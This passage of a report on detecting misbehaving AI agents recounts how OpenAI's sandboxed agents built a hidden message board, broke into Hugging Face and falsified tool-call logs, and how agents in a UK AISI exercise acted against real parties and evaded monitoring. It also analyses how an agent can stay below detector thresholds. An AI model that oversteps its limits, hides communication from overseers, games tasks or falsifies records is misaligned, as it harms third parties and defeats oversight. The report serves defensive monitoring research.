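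AEBA gives each event an anomaly score from 0 to 1, based on the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the behaviour of the agent's peers. Each company decides how to weight these factors. Two products could therefore follow the format and give the same event different scores, so a threshold that worked in one might not work in the other.

Sharif illustrates the method with an imaginary shopping agent that normally makes payments of around $40, 95% of them through Stripe. A prompt injection makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through a different payment system, producing 15 events in 30 seconds when the usual rate is eight a minute. Almost any detector would notice this, because the recipient, payment system, amount and rate are all unusual at once. A single $45 payment to a new recipient through Stripe would be a much better test, since a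 shopping agent might make one on a normal day.

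## What did the records show when OpenAI's agents built an unsanctioned message board?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages through a shared software service, and hundreds of them later broke into another company's systems. OpenAI saw several signs of this but stopped the agents only after the attack. The incident is a useful test case for contact monitoring because investigators published details of how, and how much, the agents communicated.

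### How the message board grew

OpenAI trains and tests models in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers. In most runs, each agent is supposed to work alone, and many agents have no internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted repository of software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent left the first note there on 12 May. The agent was in a training run and needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it saved a message asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages, so they didn't have to break into anything.

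In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository after an outage, which erased the notes. On 7 July, it resumed its cybersecurity tests, including one called ExploitGym. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board were among those 198.

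*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the new board grew. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by creating a directory in the repository named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents replied by creating directories of their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

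The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring software would check how they had obtained them. They looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. The next day, the same agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its production servers and downloading private data and source code.

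No outsider had taken control of these agents, so they were misaligned rather than compromised. But many of them had been working on their own tasks until they read other agents' messages, which affected them much as a prompt injection would. While the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it. Comparing agents' behavior with a baseline might detect this kind of sudden change.

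### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged port sweeps | Responders traced them to ExploitGym and the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
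| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the repository and removed the shared login from new runs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI system had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests linked to the repository | OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

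A *port sweep* contacts many machines to find out which services they offer. In a contact graph, it would look like the star that Neil searched for at Los Alamos, with many new edges leading out of one node. So one of the ordinary security tools flagged an unusual pattern of contact two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The responders also found the right explanation for that alert, including the message board. The failure was in deciding what to do next. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps scanning a network seemed unremarkable for agents whose task was to break into software. If so, a more accurate detector would have made little difference, because the responders already knew the alert was real.

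According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company had seen both the board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know the board existed or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security breach of one service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume, and the agents had a new board within two days.

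OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An alert about communication in May might not have done so, since staff saw some of that communication themselves and the runs continued.

### Which contact graph would have shown the board?

Nobody ran a contact-based detector on this traffic, so whether one would have flagged the agents can only be inferred from how they communicated. The answer depends heavily on what the graph includes.

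A graph of approved channels between agents would have stayed empty. OpenAI has a collaboration tool that lets an agent start subagents and exchange messages with them, but the agents on the board were supposed to work independently and didn't use it. The empty graph would have matched what an operator expected. The detectors for agent teams described earlier, such as G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, would also have had no edges to analyze, because they rely on knowing which agents read each other's messages.

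Any shared service can cause missing edges. Suppose the example company's purchasing agent saves a note to a shared drive and the ledger agent opens it an hour later. The log contains two contacts with the drive and none between the agents, although one has sent the other a message.

#### Agents and services

A graph that includes services as nodes would have contained the relevant traffic, but comparing that traffic with a list of past contacts wouldn't have flagged it. Agents routinely contacted the repository to install packages, so it was already on the list.

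The graph would have been more useful if it had distinguished reading from writing. An agent that only needs to install packages has little reason to save files or create directories. On that basis, the first file that agents are known to have written to the repository, on 20 April, would have been unusual, and so would the first note, on 12 May. These early writes were the best opportunity to detect the activity against a baseline, because the records did not yet contain unsanctioned traffic. A baseline built in June would have included weeks of notes, which might have counted as normal.

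Even the distinction between reading and writing is imperfect. The repository kept a copy of each item agents requested, along with the item's name. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents exploited this by requesting web pages with invented names, which other agents could see. In a log, these requests would look like attempts to read something.

#### Volume

Traffic volume would probably have triggered an alert eventually, since in July it was enough to bring down the repository. But it would have been a poor way to find the first messages, because the 53 agents that posted in the new board's first three hours averaged between seven and eight messages an hour each. Installing one large program can involve more requests than that.

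Sharing files made the traffic much heavier because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and store each one as a separate entry. Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them pieces of roughly 6,000 files. The agents started sharing files on the morning of 9 July, about two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so an alert based on volume could still have come in time.

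The number of files alone wouldn't have shown that the agents were communicating. The message board made up only 6% of the about 20 million files and directories in its part of the repository. Most of the rest seemed to come from agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that many agents were misusing the repository independently.

#### Content

The names of the directories were much more distinctive than their number. A package repository mostly contains the names of packages and versions, but the agents' entries contained words such as "ASK", "ANSWER" and "URGENT". A detector that measured how much each new name differed from normal ones might have flagged the first request for help. The agents also began their messages with "zz", and OpenAI later searched for those letters to find the transcripts of agents that had used the board. That search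 was easy only because the investigators already knew about the prefix.

#### The repository's own contacts

The clearest deviation may have been in what the repository contacted rather than what the agents did. OpenAI had given the repository internet access only to download packages. From 26 May, agents used it to reach other places on the internet, and on 8 July they used it to open a public bug-tracking site.

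A service that downloads packages has a narrower job than almost any agent, so its normal contacts should be easy to learn. Checking its requests against a list of past destinations could have flagged the bug tracker as new, and blocking destinations not on the list could have prevented the contact. This method would have detected the internet access but not the message board, which needed no outside contact. It would also have missed misuse of a site that the service had good reason to contact.

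#### Linking the agents to each other

An operator could also turn the agent-and-service graph into a graph of agents by adding an edge from writer to reader whenever one agent reads something another has written. This would reveal a group where there should be none, but not much about how it worked, because any agent that listed the board's directories could see everyone's messages. If all 1,200 agents listed them, the graph would have about 1.4 million edges.

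The method would also need to ignore ordinary packages, because one agent's request can leave a copy of a package in the repository and another agent can install that copy without the two communicating. Agents addressed about 25,000 of the messages to particular recipients, so the messages' text would be a better guide to who was working with whom.

### The shared login hid who was who

Until July, many runs used the same login for the repository, so a log organised by account would have shown them as one very busy user.

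Suppose 1,000 agents share a login and each makes 40 requests a day. If one agent starts making 440, its traffic rises elevenfold, but the account's total rises only 1%, from 40,000 to 40,400. A shared login therefore hides changes in a single agent's volume. It affects a detector that looks for new kinds of contact less, because the first note would still have been unusual for the whole account, though the operator would then have had to find out which agent wrote it.

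Removing the shared login in July didn't solve this. According to OpenAI, the agent that started the new board used requests that required no login. An operator would have needed another identifier, such as a record of which sandbox sent each request.

The names agents used on the board were not a reliable substitute. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages. Sharif proposes similar signing for agents' records, but here the agents used it to identify each other, without the operator's involvement.

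Wijk and colleagues identified the writers afterwards by matching messages with the agents' transcripts, which record the commands each agent ran. They searched for the command that had posted each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and estimated from this that the agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The information needed to connect messages with agents therefore existed, but not in a form a detector could have used at the time.

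Transcripts can also be inaccurate. At least 96 contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, the earlier assumption that an agent can't alter the records was unsafe here, particularly since some agents had gained administrator access to the repository. Network records kept on separate equipment would have been harder for them to reach.

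OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository. Some agents used other parts of the repository, and some passed files through outside services. A monitor designed around the main board would have missed these other channels.

The scale would also have made any alert slow to investigate. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read most of the material. They warn that it made errors they didn't catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, where it ran about 5% of the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

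### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face found the attack through anomaly detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's software collects security records from across its systems, and a language model helps separate real signals from daily noise. The company noticed the intrusion by connecting several signals, not from any single alert.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the company locked them out on Monday 13 July. The attack had slowed by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had stopped running, apparently for a reason outside their control. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response that weekend was slower.

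The Hugging Face intrusion was better suited to anomaly detection than OpenAI's message board. The agents broke into the network, used stolen credentials and moved from one group of machines to another, much like the human attackers that Hopper was designed to detect. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). On the message board, by contrast, agents used a service they had permission to use, and most of their messages went through without errors.

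Hugging Face doesn't report how many false alarms its system raises, so its success shows that the method can work but not how much effort it takes to run. The company could not tell whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, when its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

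### When is communication between agents a problem?

OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through the collaboration tool. It considered the July communication unacceptable because agents with different tasks had found their own way to collaborate outside that tool. OpenAI believes the behaviour resulted from the training to collaborate, because agents that had learned to benefit from working together looked for ways to do so when the tool was unavailable.

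A detector therefore needs a record of which agents are working on the same task and which channels they may use, because not every message between agents is suspicious. An operator could then apply a simple rule that agents on separate tasks should not exchange anything. They would need a baseline only for the contacts that the rule allows.

Counting messages may not reveal that unauthorised communication is becoming more serious. In one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI found the increase by using other models to review the agents' written reasoning.

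#### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI is relying mainly on this kind of review, known as chain-of-thought monitoring. It aims to cover every use of its models that involves tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The monitoring models examine agents' actions as well as their reasoning. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved the system using lessons from this incident. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate.

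Some of the other changes are closer to contact monitoring. OpenAI is setting up a common standard for monitoring network activity and account use across its research systems. It is also adding sensors to detect unusual activity on individual machines and restricting which outside destinations those systems can reach.

The new rules for responding to alerts may matter as much as the detectors. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. Under such a rule, the responders who found the message board on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. The rule will also interrupt legitimate work whenever a false alarm takes more than 30 minutes to explain.

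OpenAI said its new monitoring controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, Fortune (2026) reported in August. A log of which sandbox contacted which service would probably take far less computing, because no language model has to read it, but it would contain much less information about what the agents were trying to do.

### A second case at the UK AI Security Institute

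The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a smaller case on 28 July 2026. *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

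Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet, so contact with an outside site was not in itself a violation. AISI's general security monitoring exposed the agents when it flagged an unusual kind of contact: data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

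One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents working with software ordinarily connect to GitHub, so these contacts would have been much harder to detect than the Tor traffic.

The Tor alert concerned one run, and AISI found the rest by reviewing the transcripts of all 122. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time. It now plans to add monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen, and to restrict further which parts of the internet its agents can reach.

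## Can it catch an agent that was misaligned from the start or that tries to look normal?

A baseline learned from an agent's own record can't expose misconduct that was there from the start, because the misconduct is part of the record. An agent that starts out well and changes later is easier to detect, but smaller changes take longer to detect. They also tend to do less harm, so a baseline may limit some misconduct that it never detects.

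### Misconduct in the learning period

Detectors that learn normal behavior from past records are usually built on the assumption that those records contain no anomalies. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this is rarely true, because nobody knows in advance which records are anomalous. Researchers call training data with undetected anomalies *contaminated*.

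Detectors work less well when their training data contain anomalies. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which compares eleven detectors, warns that attacks in the training data distort what a detector learns to treat as normal. Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, tested their own detector, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Its accuracy fell as the share of anomalies in those data rose, although using more neighbours reduced the loss.

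Cleaning the training data can help. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) estimates how much each training record helps a model generalise, and uses this to separate anomalies from normal records. The results were about as good as those from training on normal records alone, and often better.

This could work if an intruder had controlled the purchasing agent for two days of a three-month learning period. It would be much less useful if the agent had favoured one supplier all along, because the biased orders would not be a small, odd group.

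Suppose ten suppliers offer equally good terms, so an unbiased buyer would give each about 10% of the orders. The purchasing agent has given one of them 30% since the company installed it. The log includes the supplier's name in each order's topic. In the next 100 orders, the favoured supplier gets 30. Whether this looks unusual depends on where the baseline comes from.

| Source of the baseline | Expected orders to the favoured supplier | Distance of 30 from the expected number |
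|---|---|---|
| The agent's own record | 30 | None |
| Nine other copies of the same model | 30 | None |
| Another developer's model with half the bias | 20 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Unbiased human buyers | 10 | 6.7 standard deviations |

A peer group of copies doesn't help here because the copies share their training and so probably have the same bias. Adding more copies would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce its bias.

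A clean record doesn't prove that an agent has good dispositions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if an agent's behaviour depends on signs that someone is evaluating it, a finite record may fit several dispositions, some of which would lead to bad behaviour later. A baseline from a clean learning period would still be useful, because later bad behaviour might show up as a change from it.

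### Other sources of a baseline

The human buyers' records show the bias clearly, but they can be out of date. If the favoured supplier had cut its prices since the agent took over, 30 orders might be reasonable. To avoid this problem, the company could give some of the same requests to a trusted person, or to a simple program that picks the lowest price, and compare the choices order by order.

A company can also compare an agent's behaviour with its declared purpose. If the agent is supposed to use the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, the company can check each order against the catalogue. If the favoured supplier was the cheapest for only 12 of the 30 orders it received, the other 18 would need an explanation. This check works from the first day, but only if the purpose is specific enough to test. It would be hard to check an agent this way if its purpose was to "do useful research".

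The company could also run another developer's model on the same requests. This exposes a bias only if the two models don't share it, and models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

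The same problem appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose a model for comparison. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved measures how alike they are. After adjusting for the mix of characters in the texts, they checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most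 similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139).

These studies measured mistakes on tests and forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models share a disposition such as favouring a supplier. They still suggest that agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are unbiased. Disagreement is more useful because the company can then check the orders on which the models differ.

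### How small a change can a monitor detect?

Even when the baseline is sound, an agent may keep its behaviour close to it. How well any detector can do then depends on how far the agent diverges from the baseline in each event and how many events the detector can use.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For each possible contact or topic, multiply the agent's probability by the natural logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the baseline probability, then add up the results. For an agent that gives the favoured supplier 30% of its orders instead of 10%:

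D = 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 0.154

If the agent gave the supplier 11.4% of its orders instead of 10%, D would be only about 0.001.

For n independent events, every detector is subject to this limit:

False alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

The miss rate is the share of bad cases that the detector fails to flag. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, explains the mathematics behind the limit, which takes three steps:

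1. A detector divides all possible records into those that trigger an alarm and those that don't. Its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate only if the agent's behaviour makes the alarm records more likely than normal behaviour does. The largest possible gap is called the *total variation distance*.
2. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence.
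3. Divergence adds up over independent events, so n events have a total divergence of nD.

With D = 0.001, the two error rates after 100 events must add up to at least 0.78. A detector that flagged agents at random would have a total of 1, so 100 events don't help much. At 2,000 events, nD reaches 2 and the lower limit falls to zero, so the formula no longer rules out perfect detection.

This doesn't mean that perfect detection is possible after 2,000 events. Canonne recommends another inequality, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, which replaces √(nD/2) with √(1 − e^(−nD)) and stays below 1 for any number of events. The table gives both limits for D = 0.001.

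| Events | Minimum total error, Pinsker | Minimum total error, Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.003 |

Both inequalities are true, so the higher figure in each row applies.

Real detectors can do much worse than the limit, especially if they have to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the company raises an alarm when the favoured supplier gets at least 18 of 100 orders. An unbiased agent would trigger the alarm about 1% of the time, and an agent that gave the supplier 11.4% of its orders would trigger it only about 3% of the time.

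### How long does a monitor have to watch?

The number of events a monitor needs is roughly proportional to 1/D. The purchasing agent takes nearly two years to place 2,000 orders at three a day. With the much larger bias of 30%, Pinsker's limit reaches zero after 13 orders, which take less than a week.

For small changes, D is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Canonne gives the example of distinguishing a biased coin from a fair one. By the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, a test that is right 95% of the time needs at least 330 tosses if the coin lands heads 55% of the time, and about 1,330 if it lands heads 52.5% of the time.

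The company can shorten the wait by pooling records. If it runs ten copies of the purchasing agent with the same bias, they place 2,000 orders in about two months. Because the copies share the bias, the company can't detect it by comparing them with each other, but it can compare their combined orders with a trusted baseline sooner than it could with one copy's orders.

A monitor that runs continuously has to decide after each event whether to raise an alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the trade-off between false alarms and delay. In its example, a simple rule detects a change 60 observations late (two months at one observation a day), while a faster rule raises a false alarm.

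A standard method called CUSUM does better by adding up weak evidence. For each event, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the event's probability under the suspected misconduct to its probability under the baseline. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If the change is large enough, the average delay is roughly ln(γ) ÷ D, where γ is the average number of events between false alarms. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the company can make false alarms much rarer without waiting much longer for real ones.

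This advantage disappears if the agent's change is small enough. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary that knows γ and chooses its behaviour accordingly. If D is about 1/γ or less, the delay grows in proportion to γ. With a false alarm every 10,000 events on average and D = 0.0001, the paper's formula gives an average delay of about 4,600 events. If D is smaller still, a real alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one, so an alarm gives almost no information about the agent.

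The analysis makes detection easier by assuming that the company already knows what the misconduct looks like, which CUSUM requires. A company that doesn't know which supplier its agent favours would have to test for each of the ten, and would need more evidence to keep the same false alarm rate.

### When events depend on each other

The formulas above assume independent events, but an agent's contacts often depend on each other, which can slow detection. If the purchasing agent splits each large purchase into ten orders to the same supplier, 2,000 orders contain only 200 separate choices. The company would need 20,000 orders to get as much evidence as 2,000 independent ones provide.

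Dependence between messages can also speed up detection if the model accounts for it. Suppose an agent sends half its messages to the manager and half to the ledger agent, and switches recipient after 90% of messages. If it starts choosing between them at random, each still gets half the messages. D for single messages is therefore zero, and counting messages per recipient would never reveal the change.

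*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who extended CUSUM theory to dependent events. Lai's version replaces D with I, the average evidence per event when the model calculates each event's probability from the events before it. In the example, I is 0.51, so a model of the sequence could detect the change in fewer than 20 messages, even with only one false alarm per 10,000 messages.

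Lai also studied detectors that keep only a recent window of events. The window needs at least about ln(1/α) ÷ I events, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm within the window. With I = 0.001 and α = 1%, this is about 4,600 events. Sharif's proposed 90-day baseline would cover only 270 of the purchasing agent's orders, too few to reliably detect a bias this small.

### Does looking normal keep an agent harmless?

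An agent that stays close to its baseline to avoid detection may be able to do only a small part of the harm it otherwise could. For example, raising a supplier's share of orders from 10% to 11.4% diverts only about one order in 70.

The table shows CUSUM applied to the purchasing agent, with one false alarm per 10,000 orders on average. Its figures come from approximations that Ramtin and colleagues proved accurate for very small changes, so those for a 30% share are rougher.

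| Favoured supplier's share | D | Average orders before an alarm | Orders diverted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.154 | 40 | 8 |
| 11.4% | 0.001 | 1,700 | 23 |
| 10.4% | 0.00009 | 4,800 | 19 |

The agent with the smallest bias goes undetected for more than four years but diverts only 19 orders in that time. Ramtin and colleagues prove a more general result. If harm per event is proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, then total harm before detection grows no faster than γ^(1−ρ). Here ρ is 0.5, because the number of diverted orders is roughly proportional to the square root of D. A company that made false alarms four times rarer would therefore allow about twice as many diverted orders.

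This is a good argument for keeping a baseline even if it rarely catches an agent. It applies only to harm that builds up slowly, though, and it depends on someone stopping the agent after an alarm. OpenAI's responders found the message board in June, but the run continued.

#### Harm through ordinary contacts

The argument fails completely when an agent can do harm without departing from the baseline, because the theorem assumes this is impossible. The ledger agent, for example, queries salaries every month as part of its job, and it could make a normal query and then deliberately miscalculate somebody's pay. The contact, timing and topic would all be the same as usual, so D would be zero however long the company watched. A list of permitted contacts would not help either, so the company would have to check the payments.

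#### A single serious act

Staying close to the baseline gives weaker protection against a single disastrous act. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is a study of a common training method that penalises a model for diverging from a more trusted one. Cohen and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if the trusted model is very unlikely to cause them.

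But even an unlikely act can be too great a risk if it would do enough harm. Suppose an agent's total divergence over 100 events is 0.1, which is too small for any detector to flag reliably. An act with a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline could then have a chance of up to about 1.2%. That might be acceptable for a misplaced order but not for deleting the company's accounts.

#### A baseline that allows too much

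Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned that the trusted model is usually a learned imitation of people. An imitation can't predict with certainty what people would do in a new situation, so it has to assign some probability to things they would never do. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitation while behaving very differently from people.

Contact baselines have the same weakness. With add-one smoothing, the invoice agent could send one message in 13 to parties it had never contacted and still match its baseline almost exactly. A better-tuned baseline would allow fewer new contacts but would still have to allow some.

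More training data may not help much. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to an idealised imitation when a situation is unprecedented and simple to describe. More data helps only by making such situations rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous data sets. They also trained a language model with a penalty for diverging from the openly available model Mixtral, and found that it exploited Mixtral's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results.

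They propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that if an event is extremely unlikely when the person acts, it stays unlikely when such an imitator acts. The ideal version would take too much computation to run, so nobody has tested it directly. A company could still apply the idea by sending an agent's unfamiliar cases to a person instead of relying on the baseline to estimate how normal they are.

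### Tests against attackers who try to blend in

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on attacks written to resemble ordinary messages. On common-sense questions, G-Safeguard had an F1 score of 0.74 and BlindGuard 0.58. G-Safeguard also wrongly flagged 20% of harmless agents.

Both detectors analyse a team's messages round by round, so they did much worse when agents worked at their own pace instead of in shared rounds, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.35. Most companies' agents don't take turns, so this weakness may matter more in practice than any attempt by an agent to look normal.

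### Looking inside the model

Xu and colleagues tested these detectors against their own, AcMAS, which they presented in July 2026. It uses the model's *activations* rather than contacts. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text, and an attack may change them even if the agent's messages still look ordinary.

AcMAS takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each response. It averages them over a set of harmless runs to get a standard for normal activity, then measures how far each new response points away from that standard:

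Score = 1 − cosine similarity to the normal average

It flags any agent that scores above 0.12. About 50 harmless runs were enough to get nearly the best results, and the check added about 0.2% to the model's running time.

| Average over five attack scenarios | F1, shared rounds | F1, own pace |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Best graph detector | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The 0.38 comes from the paper's summary. Its detailed results give G-Safeguard an average of 0.43, which still leaves a large gap.

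AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless agents. In the company with 10,000 agents, even a 4% rate would produce 400 false alarms a day if AcMAS scored each agent once daily. It would therefore work better as a second check on agents that a contact baseline had already flagged than as an alarm by itself. The two methods could catch different cases, because an attack may change an agent's activations without changing its contacts, or the reverse. Xu and colleagues compared the methods but did not test them in combination.

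AcMAS also tries to correct a flagged agent by moving its activations back towards the normal average, instead of isolating it. On a task that needed five specialised agents, the team finished 96% of the time with this correction, compared with 68% when G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged. These figures measure only whether the team produced a final answer, not whether it was right.

Like a contact baseline, the method has a problem with agents that were misaligned from the start. If the model's own dispositions are bad, the supposedly harmless runs will include the activations that go with them. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS only on agents that an attacker had compromised, so their results don't show whether it could detect a misaligned one. The results also don't show how well AcMAS would do against an attacker who gradually shifts the activations it treats as normal.

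AcMAS needs direct access to the model's activations, so a company can use it on an open-weight model it runs itself but not on one it rents through a vendor's interface. A company that uses both kinds of model would need another way to monitor the rented agents, and a separate normal average for each model it runs itself.
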